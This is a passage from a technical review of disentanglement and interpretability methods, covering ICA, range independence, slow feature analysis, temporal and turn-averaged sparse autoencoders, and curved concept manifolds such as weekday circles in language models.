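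The Gaussian prior has the same weakness here as in ICA. Rotating the latents does not change the distance between $q(z)$ and a round Gaussian, so this part of the penalty cannot favour the true axes. Any preference for them must come from elsewhere. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim et al., 2022) notes that common autoencoder architectures supply a helpful bias in practice.

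Locatello and colleagues tested how much such biases help. They trained more than 12,000 models to compare six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, on seven datasets of simple images whose true factors were known. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. Runs with poor settings often outscored runs with good ones because of the seed.

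Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels. Quantities such as reconstruction error showed no clear relationship to disentanglement. Reusing settings that had worked well before also did not reliably lead to good results. With a new seed but the same dataset and measure, models trained with those settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when both the dataset and the measure were different.

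The penalties mostly worked as intended, making the randomly drawn latents less correlated. But people usually use the encoder's *means* as the representation, and for most methods these became more correlated as the penalty grew. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and reached the same main conclusions.

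The networks were small and the images artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's language models. Choosing between runs is still a problem, however, because SAEs also learn different latents from different seeds, and real networks come with no known true factors to score them against.

### Extra information and simpler mixing

One remedy is to observe something in addition to the data. *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (2021) describes a general framework in which researchers also record an auxiliary variable $u$, and the factors need to be independent only once $u$ is known:

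$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_j p(z_j \mid u)$$

The auxiliary variable may be a class label or the environment the data came from. Time can play a similar role, which leads to methods based on smoothness.

Two Gaussian sources show why this helps. Suppose that both have variance 1 in one environment, where every rotation fits equally well. In a second environment, the first source has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. The outputs rotated by 45 degrees now have covariance

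$$\tfrac12(4 - 1) = 1.5$$

so they are no longer independent, while the true sources still are. The two environments together identify sources that neither could identify if the variances were equal in both. The environments must differ in the right way, though. If both variances had risen to 4, the cloud would still be round and the second environment would add nothing. Theorems for nonlinear mixing need stronger versions of the same requirement.

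Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) use class labels in this way in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*. In one example, pictures of sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while pictures of turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". They prove that, under certain conditions, comparing the two classes separates the concepts found only in sharks from those found in turtles. This comparison may still leave "predator" and "sleek body" mixed together, but comparing a sufficiently diverse set of classes separates every concept that depends on the class. The proof also requires the learned model to use no more connections between classes and concepts than the true model, so it relies on a form of sparsity, much as mechanism sparsity does.

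The labels also have to account for the correlations between concepts. Zheng and colleagues observe that "wings" and "feathers" are correlated, but become independent once we know the animal is a bird. The broader label "animal" would not remove that correlation. For language models, it is unclear which labels would make thousands of concepts independent.

Another remedy is to limit the mixing function. Let $J$ be the matrix whose column $j$ gives the direction and speed at which the observation moves when factor $j$ changes slightly. A local isometry preserves small distances, like bending a sheet of paper without stretching it, so that

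$$J^\top J = I$$

Two such descriptions of the same data can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. This rules out the distortions in Locatello and colleagues' proof, and linear ICA can solve the remaining problem if at most one factor is Gaussian. However, the condition on the descriptions is strict. Moving a large object by a centimetre changes more pixels than moving a small one, so images of objects that vary in both position and size violate it.

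Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) propose a looser constraint in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* They start from the idea that each source should influence the mixing independently of the others. They formalize this by requiring the columns of $J$ to be perpendicular but letting them have any length, so $J^\top J$ only has to be diagonal. They give theoretical and experimental evidence that this avoids several known failures of nonlinear ICA, but no general guarantee.

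### ICA on language models

The linear representation hypothesis is an even stricter constraint, under which activations are weighted sums of concepts. If it holds, ordinary ICA should recover the concepts, provided they are independent, non-Gaussian and no more numerous than the dimensions. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, June 2026) applied ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

Standard ICA often fails on language model activations because a few are extremely large and some components never converge. With a million activations per layer, it converged on only 2 of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small. Scaling every activation to length 1 raised the number to 8 but discarded the information in the lengths. Accepting a layer once 95% of its components had converged raised the number to 10. For the most difficult layers, Liu and Han reduced the number of components.

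Annotators then examined 50 randomly chosen components from each model and tested possible labels on new sentences. They found labels for 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of those labels. For example, one component in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after". Its score was $-22.7$ (the sign is arbitrary) at that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and $1.5$ when "through" replaced it. A second expert checked the 127 labels and judged 121 supported and the other six partly supported. This audit covered only ICA components, so it does not show that they are easier to label than SAE latents.

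Liu and Han instead compared ICA with SAEs on a public benchmark. One test measured how well a classifier could recognise a concept from a small number of latents. ICA did about as well as public SAEs and better than principal component analysis. In another test, they deleted the latents most associated with one class of text and checked whether a probe for that class lost more accuracy than probes for other classes. ICA did better than the SAEs when they deleted few latents, but the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it when they deleted many. Liu and Han caution that the second test's results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

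ICA and SAEs found related but different directions. The median cosine similarity between an audited ICA component and its nearest SAE direction was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on the model. ICA components also tended to stay active over longer stretches of text. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, one component stayed active across the financial words "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE latents peaked at a single word.

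Running ICA takes far less compute than training an SAE, but it finds at most as many components as the layer has dimensions. If a layer stores many more features in superposition, ICA must miss or merge most of them. Liu and Han therefore recommend it as a first look at a model, not a replacement for SAEs.

Their results also support non-Gaussianity more directly than independence. ICA returns the least Gaussian directions, whether or not the outputs are independent. A feature that is usually near zero and occasionally large has high kurtosis, so ICA may succeed because it finds sparse features. The public SAE directions were also much less Gaussian than random ones, although SAEs are not trained to find non-Gaussian directions. Liu and Han cite a 2009 study of brain scans in which Daubechies and colleagues argued that ICA does not select for independence.

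Concept component analysis has a similar name but does not assume independence at all. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) introduced it in January 2026 in *Concept Component Analysis*, starting from a model of text in which concepts may depend on one another in any way. They prove that a language model's final activation $f(x)$ for a text $x$ is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b$$

where $\ell(x)$ lists the logarithms of the probabilities $p(z_i \mid x)$ that each concept takes each of its possible values, given the text. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model predicts the next token optimally and that the text almost completely determines the concepts.

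Recovering $\ell(x)$ from $f(x)$ again has many solutions, and Liu and colleagues use sparsity to choose among them. Their method converts the recovered values into something close to probabilities before applying the sparsity penalty. Applying an ordinary L1 penalty directly to the values, as an SAE does, would favour solutions in which concepts are present. This is because a concept with probability 0.99 has a log-probability of $-0.01$, while one with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of $-4.6$.

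Liu and colleagues tested the method on 27 counterfactual text pairs, each differing in a single concept, and trained a classifier to estimate each concept's log-probability. The learned latents correlated with these estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for several kinds of SAE. This favours their method, but the comparison uses the quantity that latents should represent under their own theory. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the new latents often did better than SAE latents, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also did better on nearly all of eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data.

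### When concepts are correlated

Liu and colleagues had good reason to drop independence, because real concepts are often correlated. Roth and colleagues give the example of animal pictures, in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose that the pictures have these frequencies:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 45% | 5% |
| Camel | 5% | 45% |

Let $a$ be $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and let $b$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. Their correlation is 0.8. ICA returns uncorrelated latents, so it cannot return both $a$ and $b$. If it uses excess kurtosis, it instead chooses scaled versions of

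$$a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad a - b$$

The sum distinguishes the two typical scenes, and the difference is nonzero only for unusual pairings of animal and background, so neither latent represents an animal or a background. More data would not correct this, because the assumption of independence is wrong.

Roth and colleagues replace independence with a weaker condition, which they call factorized support. It requires only range independence, meaning that one factor's value does not limit the values that another can take:

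$$\mathrm{supp}\; p(z) = \mathrm{supp}\; p(z_1) \times \dots \times \mathrm{supp}\; p(z_m)$$

where the support, written supp, is the set of values with nonzero probability. The true description of the animal pictures passes, because all four combinations occur, however rarely. The sum and difference fail. When $a + b$ is 2, $a - b$ must be 0, although it can be 2 or $-2$ in other pictures. Range independence therefore gives the right answer here, while full independence gives the wrong one.

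To turn this into a training penalty, Roth and colleagues take every pair of latents and combine each value of one with each value of the other. They find the combination farthest from its nearest real example in the batch and penalise that distance. They check only pairs because larger combinations are too numerous. Ten latents with ten values each have 10 billion complete combinations but only 4,500 pairs of values.

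The penalty consistently improved disentanglement, by as much as 61% over standard methods, in experiments with more than 20,000 models, three main benchmarks and up to 14 patterns of correlation. It also improved classification by up to 28% when the correlations changed between training and testing. The experiments used benchmarks with known factors.

Range independence does not solve the nonlinear problem. Locatello and colleagues' transformation maps the set of possible values onto itself, so the mixed latents have the same ranges as the true ones. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they still rely on the autoencoder's biases to find the right solution.

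Another reply to the objection is that factors can be independent in what they *do* even if they are correlated in how often they occur. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) develop this idea in *Mechanistic Independence*. Their simplest condition says that no two factors affect the same part of the observation. If $g_p(s)$ is the value of pixel $p$, then for any two single-number factors $s_i$ and $s_j$,

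$$\frac{\partial g_p}{\partial s_i} \cdot \frac{\partial g_p}{\partial s_j} = 0 \quad \text{for every pixel } p$$

Suppose the animal always occupies the left half of the picture and the background the right half. Two latents that each mix the animal and the background would both change both halves, which breaks the condition that different latents affect separate pixels. Matthes and colleagues prove that a representation that meets this condition must recover the true factors, provided that no factor splits into smaller parts that also affect separate pixels. The proof makes no assumption about how often the factors occur together.

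This strong result requires a demanding condition, that different factors affect separate parts of the observation. An object's colour and shape violate it because they affect the same pixels, and lighting affects nearly all of them. Matthes and colleagues also prove versions that allow overlap, for example from shadows, but these need further assumptions. The simplest version is hard to apply to the residual stream because it depends on which coordinates we use to describe the observation, and the residual stream has no special coordinates.

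Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) bring a related idea to language models in *Superposition Without Interference?* They want to be able to change one feature without altering the effects of the others. If two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.3, adding 10 units of one raises the reading of the other by 3. They therefore trained an SAE with a penalty on such overlaps, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and adapted the language model around it. The penalty applies only to directions, so two concepts that often occur together can still have nearly perpendicular directions.

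They then replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another while the model solved word problems, running 3,960 tests across 12 names and 30 problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without it, and the model's accuracy did not change significantly. The evidence that other features were less disturbed is weaker, because on two measures of side effects the strongest penalty was slightly better than none, but two milder penalties were worse. The tests also did not involve features that the reasoning depended on, since the names had no bearing on the solutions. And because the researchers adapted the model to the SAE, the result shows that a model can work with nearly perpendicular features but does not show that the original model had them. Steering tests with correlated concepts examine more directly whether it did.

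Neither reply covers concepts that are linked by definition. Every dog is an animal, so a representation with separate latents for "dog" and "animal" can never have "dog" on and "animal" off. This violates range independence as well as ordinary independence. Matthes and colleagues' theorems do not apply either, because they require that each factor can vary at least slightly while the others stay fixed. Language has many such hierarchies, from species and cities to grammatical categories. A method that requires independent parts must leave out one level or redefine it, for example by replacing "animal" with "animal other than a dog".

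## The case for smoothness over time

Smoothness constraints use the order of the tokens, which ICA and ordinary SAEs ignore. The argument for smoothness is that the meaning of a text or scene usually changes more slowly than its surface detail, so latents that change slowly are more likely to be meaningful.

The argument began in research on vision. Wiskott (2003) points out in *Slow Feature Analysis* that a small eye movement can suddenly change the light reaching one receptor in the retina, while the objects in view change over seconds. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from language: "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." The topic, plant biology, stays the same throughout the sentence, but a feature such as "plural noun" applies only to "plants".

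### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Slow feature analysis (SFA) looks for outputs $y_1(t), y_2(t), \dots$ that depend only on the input at time $t$ and change as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \langle \dot y_j^2 \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle y_j \rangle = 0, \quad \langle y_j^2 \rangle = 1, \quad \langle y_i\, y_j \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for } i \ne j$$

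Here $\dot y_j$ is the rate of change of an output, and the angle brackets denote an average over time.

Without the conditions, the best output would be a constant, which never changes but carries no information about the input. Shrinking an output would also reduce the average squared change, by a factor of 100 if the output is divided by 10. The first two conditions together fix the variance at 1, which rules out both solutions. The last condition requires the outputs to be uncorrelated, so the second cannot copy the first.

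In practice, SFA first adds nonlinear combinations of the inputs, usually all products of two inputs, as the survey *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014) describes. It then whitens the result, as ICA does, and finds the directions that change most slowly. This always gives the best solution possible with the chosen combinations.

Suppose that the input is a mixture of a slow source $\sqrt2 \sin t$ and a fast source $\sqrt2 \sin 10t$. Their average squared changes are 1 and 100. An output at an angle $\theta$ to the slow source has an average squared change of

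$$\cos^2\theta + 100 \sin^2\theta$$

which is smallest at $\theta = 0$, so SFA recovers the slow source. The calculation does not depend on the shape of the sources' distributions, so differences in speed can separate even Gaussian sources, which ICA cannot. But if both sources change equally fast, the sum is the same at every angle. Wiskott proves this in general: any rotation of equally slow outputs is an equally good solution.

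Wiskott also worked out what SFA would return if the input placed no limits on the outputs. The slowest output is half a cosine wave stretched over the entire recording, the next is a full wave, and so on. If no moment in a recording exactly repeats another, a flexible enough function can produce these waves from any input. The outputs would then show only how much time had passed, so SFA, like causal abstraction, is informative only if the mapping is restricted.

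### Sparse changes between frames

Penalising squared changes amounts to assuming that the changes follow a Gaussian distribution. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, checked this against natural videos. They measured over 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects between frames. Most changes were small, but a few were very large. They described the changes with the prior

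$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) \propto \prod_j \exp\big(-\lambda\, |z_{t,j} - z_{t-1,j}|^{\alpha}\big)$$

where $\alpha = 2$ gives a Gaussian distribution and $\alpha = 1$ a Laplace distribution. The videos fitted best with $\alpha$ at about 0.5, which means even sparser changes than a Laplace distribution.

They then proved that if $\alpha$ is below 2, pairs of neighbouring frames determine the factors up to order and sign, even when an unknown nonlinear function produces the images. Independence alone is not enough to do this. In the proof by Locatello and colleagues, rotating Gaussian factors gives new latents that fit single images equally well. But suppose an object sometimes moves sideways and sometimes up or down, and rarely both at once. After a 45-degree rotation, every such movement changes both latents. A penalty on absolute changes, unlike a squared penalty, can therefore find the true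 axes, just as an L1 penalty on the latents can pick out the true dictionary. The factors themselves need not be sparse, since an object always has some position.

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, that each is Gaussian at any one moment, and that the learned model uses the correct $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Real videos violate the first assumption, because an object's movement often changes both its position and its apparent size. A practical version with $\alpha = 1$ still often did better than earlier methods on benchmarks with known factors. The methods for language models below are based on the same intuition as the theorem, but the theorem does not cover them.

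### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE applies smoothness only to the first 20% of its latents, the high-level ones, which are trained to have similar activations on adjacent tokens. These latents are also trained to reconstruct the SAE's input as well as they can by themselves, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The other 80% are low-level latents, which add what is missing.

To enforce this, training uses batches of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens. Let $h_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level latents of the later token in pair $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity. The contrastive loss for that pair is

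$$-\log \frac{\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The loss is low if a token resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from other pairs. Suppose that there are two pairs. If the latents are constant, every similarity is 1 and the expression equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the latents are identical within each pair and have nothing in common between pairs, it falls to $\ln(1 + 1/e) \approx 0.31$. The comparison with other pairs thus does the same job as the variance condition in SFA.

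Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs with 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance was almost the same as for ordinary SAEs, at 0.94 compared with 0.95 for Pythia and 0.75 compared with 0.75 to 0.76 for Gemma. They measured smoothness by each latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, so lower scores are smoother. For Gemma, the high-level latents scored 0.10 and the low-level ones 0.15, compared with 0.15 and 0.12 for the same two groups in a Matryoshka SAE. Across all latents, however, the scores were between 0.12 and 0.14 for every SAE and both models, so the constraint mainly sorted slow and fast latents into separate groups.

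The researchers then trained probes on the latents for multiple-choice exam questions to predict the question's subject (meaning), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). On both models, Temporal SAEs clearly outperformed ordinary ones for meaning and context, with little or no loss for syntax. The table shows, in percentage points, how changes to the Temporal SAE for Pythia-160M affected probes that used only five latents.

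| Change to the Temporal SAE | Meaning | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise squared differences, with no contrast | −7 | −10 | +1 |
| Make 50% of the latents high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Make 10% of the latents high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Compare with a random recent token, not the adjacent one | −2 | +11 | −10 |

The first row shows that penalising change without the contrast works less well. The last row shows that comparing tokens further apart improves context but worsens syntax, so the result depends on the timescale the researcher chooses.

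The loss directly rewards latents that distinguish one passage from another, so the gain in context is unsurprising. The gain in meaning is better evidence for the method because training never used the subject labels. But the separation was incomplete, since the high-level latents held about as much information about syntax as the low-level ones.

Bhalla and colleagues also used the latents to study a dataset in which people had chosen the less harmful of two AI responses. Latents for "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", which seemed unrelated to harm, were more active in the rejected responses. This was because the rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens compared with 38 for the chosen ones. A model trained on these choices might therefore learn to prefer short answers.

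In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) applied the same kind of loss to video. They measured how strongly values in one frame correlate with the same values in the next. The average correlation was 0.435 for the activations of the vision network DINOv2 and 0.277 for the latents of an ordinary TopK SAE, a drop of 36%. For example, a latent for a hand pushing an object might be active in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6. A contrastive loss raised the average to 0.299, and a stronger one combined with a Matryoshka split raised it to 0.462. Latents can legitimately be steadier than the activations, because some directions change more slowly than others. Strengthening the contrastive loss also made the reconstruction worse, so researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for steadiness.

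### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues designed Temporal Feature Analysis to avoid the SAE's assumption that tokens are independent. An SAE also uses the same prior for every token, so it assumes that the number of active latents does not depend on the position in the text. But Lubana and colleagues found that in two language models, the number of dimensions along which activations vary grows as the text goes on. They also proved that when this number reaches or exceeds the number of active latents, an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for some activations that are very close together. This could explain some of the flickering.

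They also found that the activations at up to 500 preceding tokens can explain as much as 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. Some of this is expected by chance, since 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions (the width of Gemma 2 2B) would explain about 22% of a random vector. But 80% is far higher, so the assumption that tokens are independent is clearly wrong.

Temporal Feature Analysis therefore splits each activation into two parts with a shared dictionary:

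$$x_t \approx D\,(p_t + n_t)$$

The predictable part $p_t$ comes from an attention layer, which compares the current token with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of their codes. The novel part $n_t$ is the output of an SAE applied to what the predictable part fails to reconstruct. Only the novel part is required to be sparse and assumed to be independent from token to token.

On Gemma 2 2B, the method explained 73 to 79% of the variance, about as much as the best ordinary SAEs. The predictable part made up about three quarters of the reconstruction by size, but because it was steady, it explained only 11 to 17% of the variance by itself. The novel part explained 64 to 66%.

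Lubana and colleagues tested whether the split matches slow and fast information by dividing the activations into a slow and a fast component of equal energy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable codes scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow component and 0.54 with the fast one, so they capture mainly fast information.

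The next test used 50 synthetic stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. The codes of ordinary SAEs showed little of this structure and tended to group repeats of the same word, such as every "and" in a story. Some of the difference could come from smoothness alone, because a weighted average over the last hundred tokens barely changes when one more token arrives, and tokens in the same event are closer together. SFA avoids this problem because its outputs depend only on the current input.

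Another test used garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", the verb is "man", but most readers initially take "the old man" as a phrase. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat", measuring how similar the codes for the subject, verb and object were. With predictable codes, the similarities were almost the same for both kinds of sentence, whereas with SAE codes they differed sharply. They conclude that the predictable codes reflect the correct interpretation. But codes too smooth to represent the ambiguity would give the same result, so this test is weak evidence.

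An intervention provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave the model a list of words produced by a random walk on a small graph, so each word was always followed by one of its neighbours. After enough words, the model's predictions followed the graph. The researchers then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another word, using a plane found from the predictable codes. For four of the nine words, the predictions changed to match the new word's neighbours. No other kind of code allowed this. The success rate is modest, but the result shows that the predictable codes can capture something that later layers use.

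Temporal SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis make different trade-offs. A Temporal SAE computes its latents from one token's activation, so it can only find what is present in that activation. Its high-level latents are sparse, and people can label them one at a time. The predictable codes in Temporal Feature Analysis can draw on the whole preceding text, which helps with long-range structure, but any number of their latents can be active at once. Lubana and colleagues labeled novel latents and studied the predictable codes mostly through their overall geometry.

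### Averaging over a whole turn

Both methods expect slow information to persist from one token to the next. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, object that latents for concepts in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions. Suppose that a latent for sarcasm is active on three of eight tokens:

$$0,\,1,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,0,\,1,\,0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,1,\,1,\,0,\,0$$

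The first sequence changes six times and the second only twice, so a smoothness penalty favours the second. But the average is 3/8 in both cases. Der and colleagues therefore train an SAE on the average activation over a turn, meaning one complete message from the user or the assistant:

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t$$

Details that vary from token to token largely cancel out, while information present in much of the turn remains.

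In one example, an assistant wrote that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for incorrect answers to this kind of number puzzle. The ordinary SAE had latents for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error.

Der and colleagues then used a language model to compare lists of latent descriptions with a structured summary of each turn. The model rated the turn-averaged list more complete in 87.9% of comparisons. But when it had to use a list to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95.0% with the strongest latents of an ordinary SAE. Averaging captures more of what a turn is like in general but less of what distinguishes it from other turns.

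*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) compared averaging with a Temporal SAE, using Qwen3.5-9B and stretches of 32 to 512 tokens. One test concerned backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another. When the researchers removed cue words such as "wait" but kept the change of plan, an SAE trained on averages still detected 66% of cases. The Temporal SAE and an ordinary SAE each detected fewer than 5%. The Temporal SAE's backtracking latent apparently depended on the cue words, even though training had encouraged it to represent lasting information. The Temporal SAE did best on the original reasoning passages, which included the cue words.

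In another test, the SAEs had to match two passages from the same document that shared few words. The correct passage was among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time for an SAE trained to predict a neighbouring passage, and 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. This comparison favours the first SAE because its training task closely resembles the test.

### Abrupt events

Smoothness is a poor assumption for brief but important events, such as the word "not" in an instruction or the moment when an assistant abandons its task. A squared penalty can blur these events because it favours gradual change even where the real change was sudden. If a latent jumps from 0 to 1 in one step, the penalty is 1, but if it rises in ten steps of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1. A penalty on absolute changes is 1 in both cases, which is another advantage of assuming sparse changes, as Klindt, Schott and colleagues do.

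Averaging can hide an event altogether. A feature with strength 8 on one token of a 400-token turn adds only 0.02 to the average, which may be too little to activate a latent. Der and colleagues also cite evidence that language models concentrate information at certain tokens. For example, the activation at a full stop can summarise the sentence before it, but an average gives that token no more weight than any other.

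The contrastive loss can also make it hard to tell when a context ended. Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated passages and found that most of the strongest high-level latents switched at the boundaries, but some stayed active in the next passage. They suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context. A loss that rewards persistence could also keep these latents active, and their activity alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

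The methods differ in what happens to the fast information:

| Method | Source of the slow latents | Where fast information goes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | One token | Low-level latents |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | The current and earlier tokens | Novel part |
| Turn-averaged SAE | The average over a turn | Lost |

With the first two methods, a sudden event can still appear in the unconstrained latents. Lubana and colleagues found that the novel codes emphasised sudden changes in a story, so people who monitor a model for such events would need to read those latents too. Der and colleagues offer a similar compromise, a nested SAE in which one group of latents reconstructs the average and all the latents together reconstruct each token.

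A smoothness constraint may also hide more in some layers than in others. When Lubana and colleagues trained their method about 80% of the way through a Llama model, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. They suggest that layers near the output discard context no longer needed to choose the next token. If so, ordinary SAEs may be better suited to those layers, and smoothness constraints to the middle of the network.

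## The case for smooth, curved concept geometry

Smoothness can apply to a concept's values as well as to time. For example, 20 degrees is close to 21, and orange lies between red and yellow. If a network gives similar values similar activations, changing the value moves the activation along a curve or surface called the concept manifold. Supporters argue that researchers should interpret whole manifolds instead of single directions, and that the constraint on the mapping should fit the manifold's shape.

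### Days, characters and colours

The best-known example is a circle formed by the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found it using a general method in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped dictionary directions with high cosine similarity in SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. The reconstructions from one group placed the seven days in order around a circle, and those from another did the same for the months.

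Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or parts that never occur together. A location can be split into latitude and longitude, which may be close to independent, and a dog's breed can be split into one feature per breed, since a dog has only one. A unit circle can't be split into its horizontal and vertical coordinates in either way. The coordinates are not independent, because when one is 1 the other must be 0, and they do occur together, because both are nonzero almost everywhere on the circle.

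The most detailed case comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), which studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among them. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, the model's line-break prediction changed. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

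A linear probe also predicted the count, explaining 98.5% of the variance. A successful linear probe therefore does not show that a concept lies along a straight line.

The curve helps the model compare the count with the line's width. As a simplification, suppose that count $i$ is at angle $\alpha i$ on a circle and width $k$ is at angle $\alpha k$. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle $\alpha\varepsilon$ before it takes their inner product, which gives

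$$\cos\big(\alpha(k - i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The inner product is largest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. If $i$ and $k$ were represented along a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to $ik$, which grows steadily and has no peak near the end of the line of text. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that perform such a rotation, each with a different offset, so together they estimate the remaining space precisely.

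In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved structures for many other concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. About 900 colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Years lay on a helix. When the researchers moved the activation in small steps from the average for low temperatures to the average for high ones, the model's probabilities for words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot" changed gradually.

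### Steering along the curve

If the model uses the curve, moving activations along it should work better than moving them in a straight line between two of its points. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then changed the activation gradually from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

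Along the curve, the model's most likely answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any day. This may be because the middle of the line is far from the activation for any day. On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22 radii from the centre.

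Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances between answers on the two curves. The table shows how well distances in activation space correlated with distances along the output curve.

| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
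| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The experiment intervened at layer 28 of 32, where changes to the activation affect the output fairly directly. Smooth outputs are therefore weaker evidence about what earlier layers represent.

### Seven days or a continuous ring?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday experiment at layer 2 of the same model. This time, as they moved at constant speed around the fitted circle, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They also found that a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28 least at the seven days and more between them, which suggests that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

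Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases for early or late times of day shift the activation towards the previous or next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps either, because the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days.

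The model may not add months by rotating around the circle. If it did, sums that pass December would be no harder than others. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered every month question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% when the answer fell in the next year.

Weekdays are an unfavourable test of continuity because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues note that colours, which do have intermediate values, could behave differently, but they did not test colours. They also found that the seven-step pattern comes partly from the model's output scores for the names of the days. The line-breaking result is stronger evidence for curved geometry because it covers 150 closely spaced values and explains how later layers use the curve. A smooth curve through a few averages is not enough to show that a concept is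 continuous.

### Rebuilding a circle from directions

Suppose that a concept does fill a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ rebuild every point exactly if their latents may be negative:

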